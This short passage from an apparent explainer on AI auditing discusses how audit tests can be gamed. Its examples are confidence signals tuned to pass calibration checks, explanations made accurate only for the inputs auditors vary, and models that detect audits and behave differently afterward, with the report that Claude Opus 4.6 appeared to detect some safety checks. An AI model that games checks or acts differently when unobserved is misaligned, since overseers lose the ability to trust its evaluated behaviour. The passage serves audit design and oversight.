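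Companies may also tune these signals to pass the tests. A system that always states its average accuracy as its confidence can pass a calibration test without helping anyone find an error, so auditors should also measure discrimination, meaning how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Reviewers who know when planted errors will arrive may be careful only then, which is a reason to plant a few throughout the year. A developer who knows which inputs an auditor will vary can make its explanations accurate for those inputs and neglect the rest.

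Auditors can keep some of their tests secret to prevent this, but then outside experts can't judge whether the tests are any good. As a compromise, auditors can publish each set of tests after using it and write new ones for the next audit, which adds to the cost. Even secret tests may not be enough for advanced models, because a model that detects an audit may behave differently when the audit is over. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to detect some safety checks.
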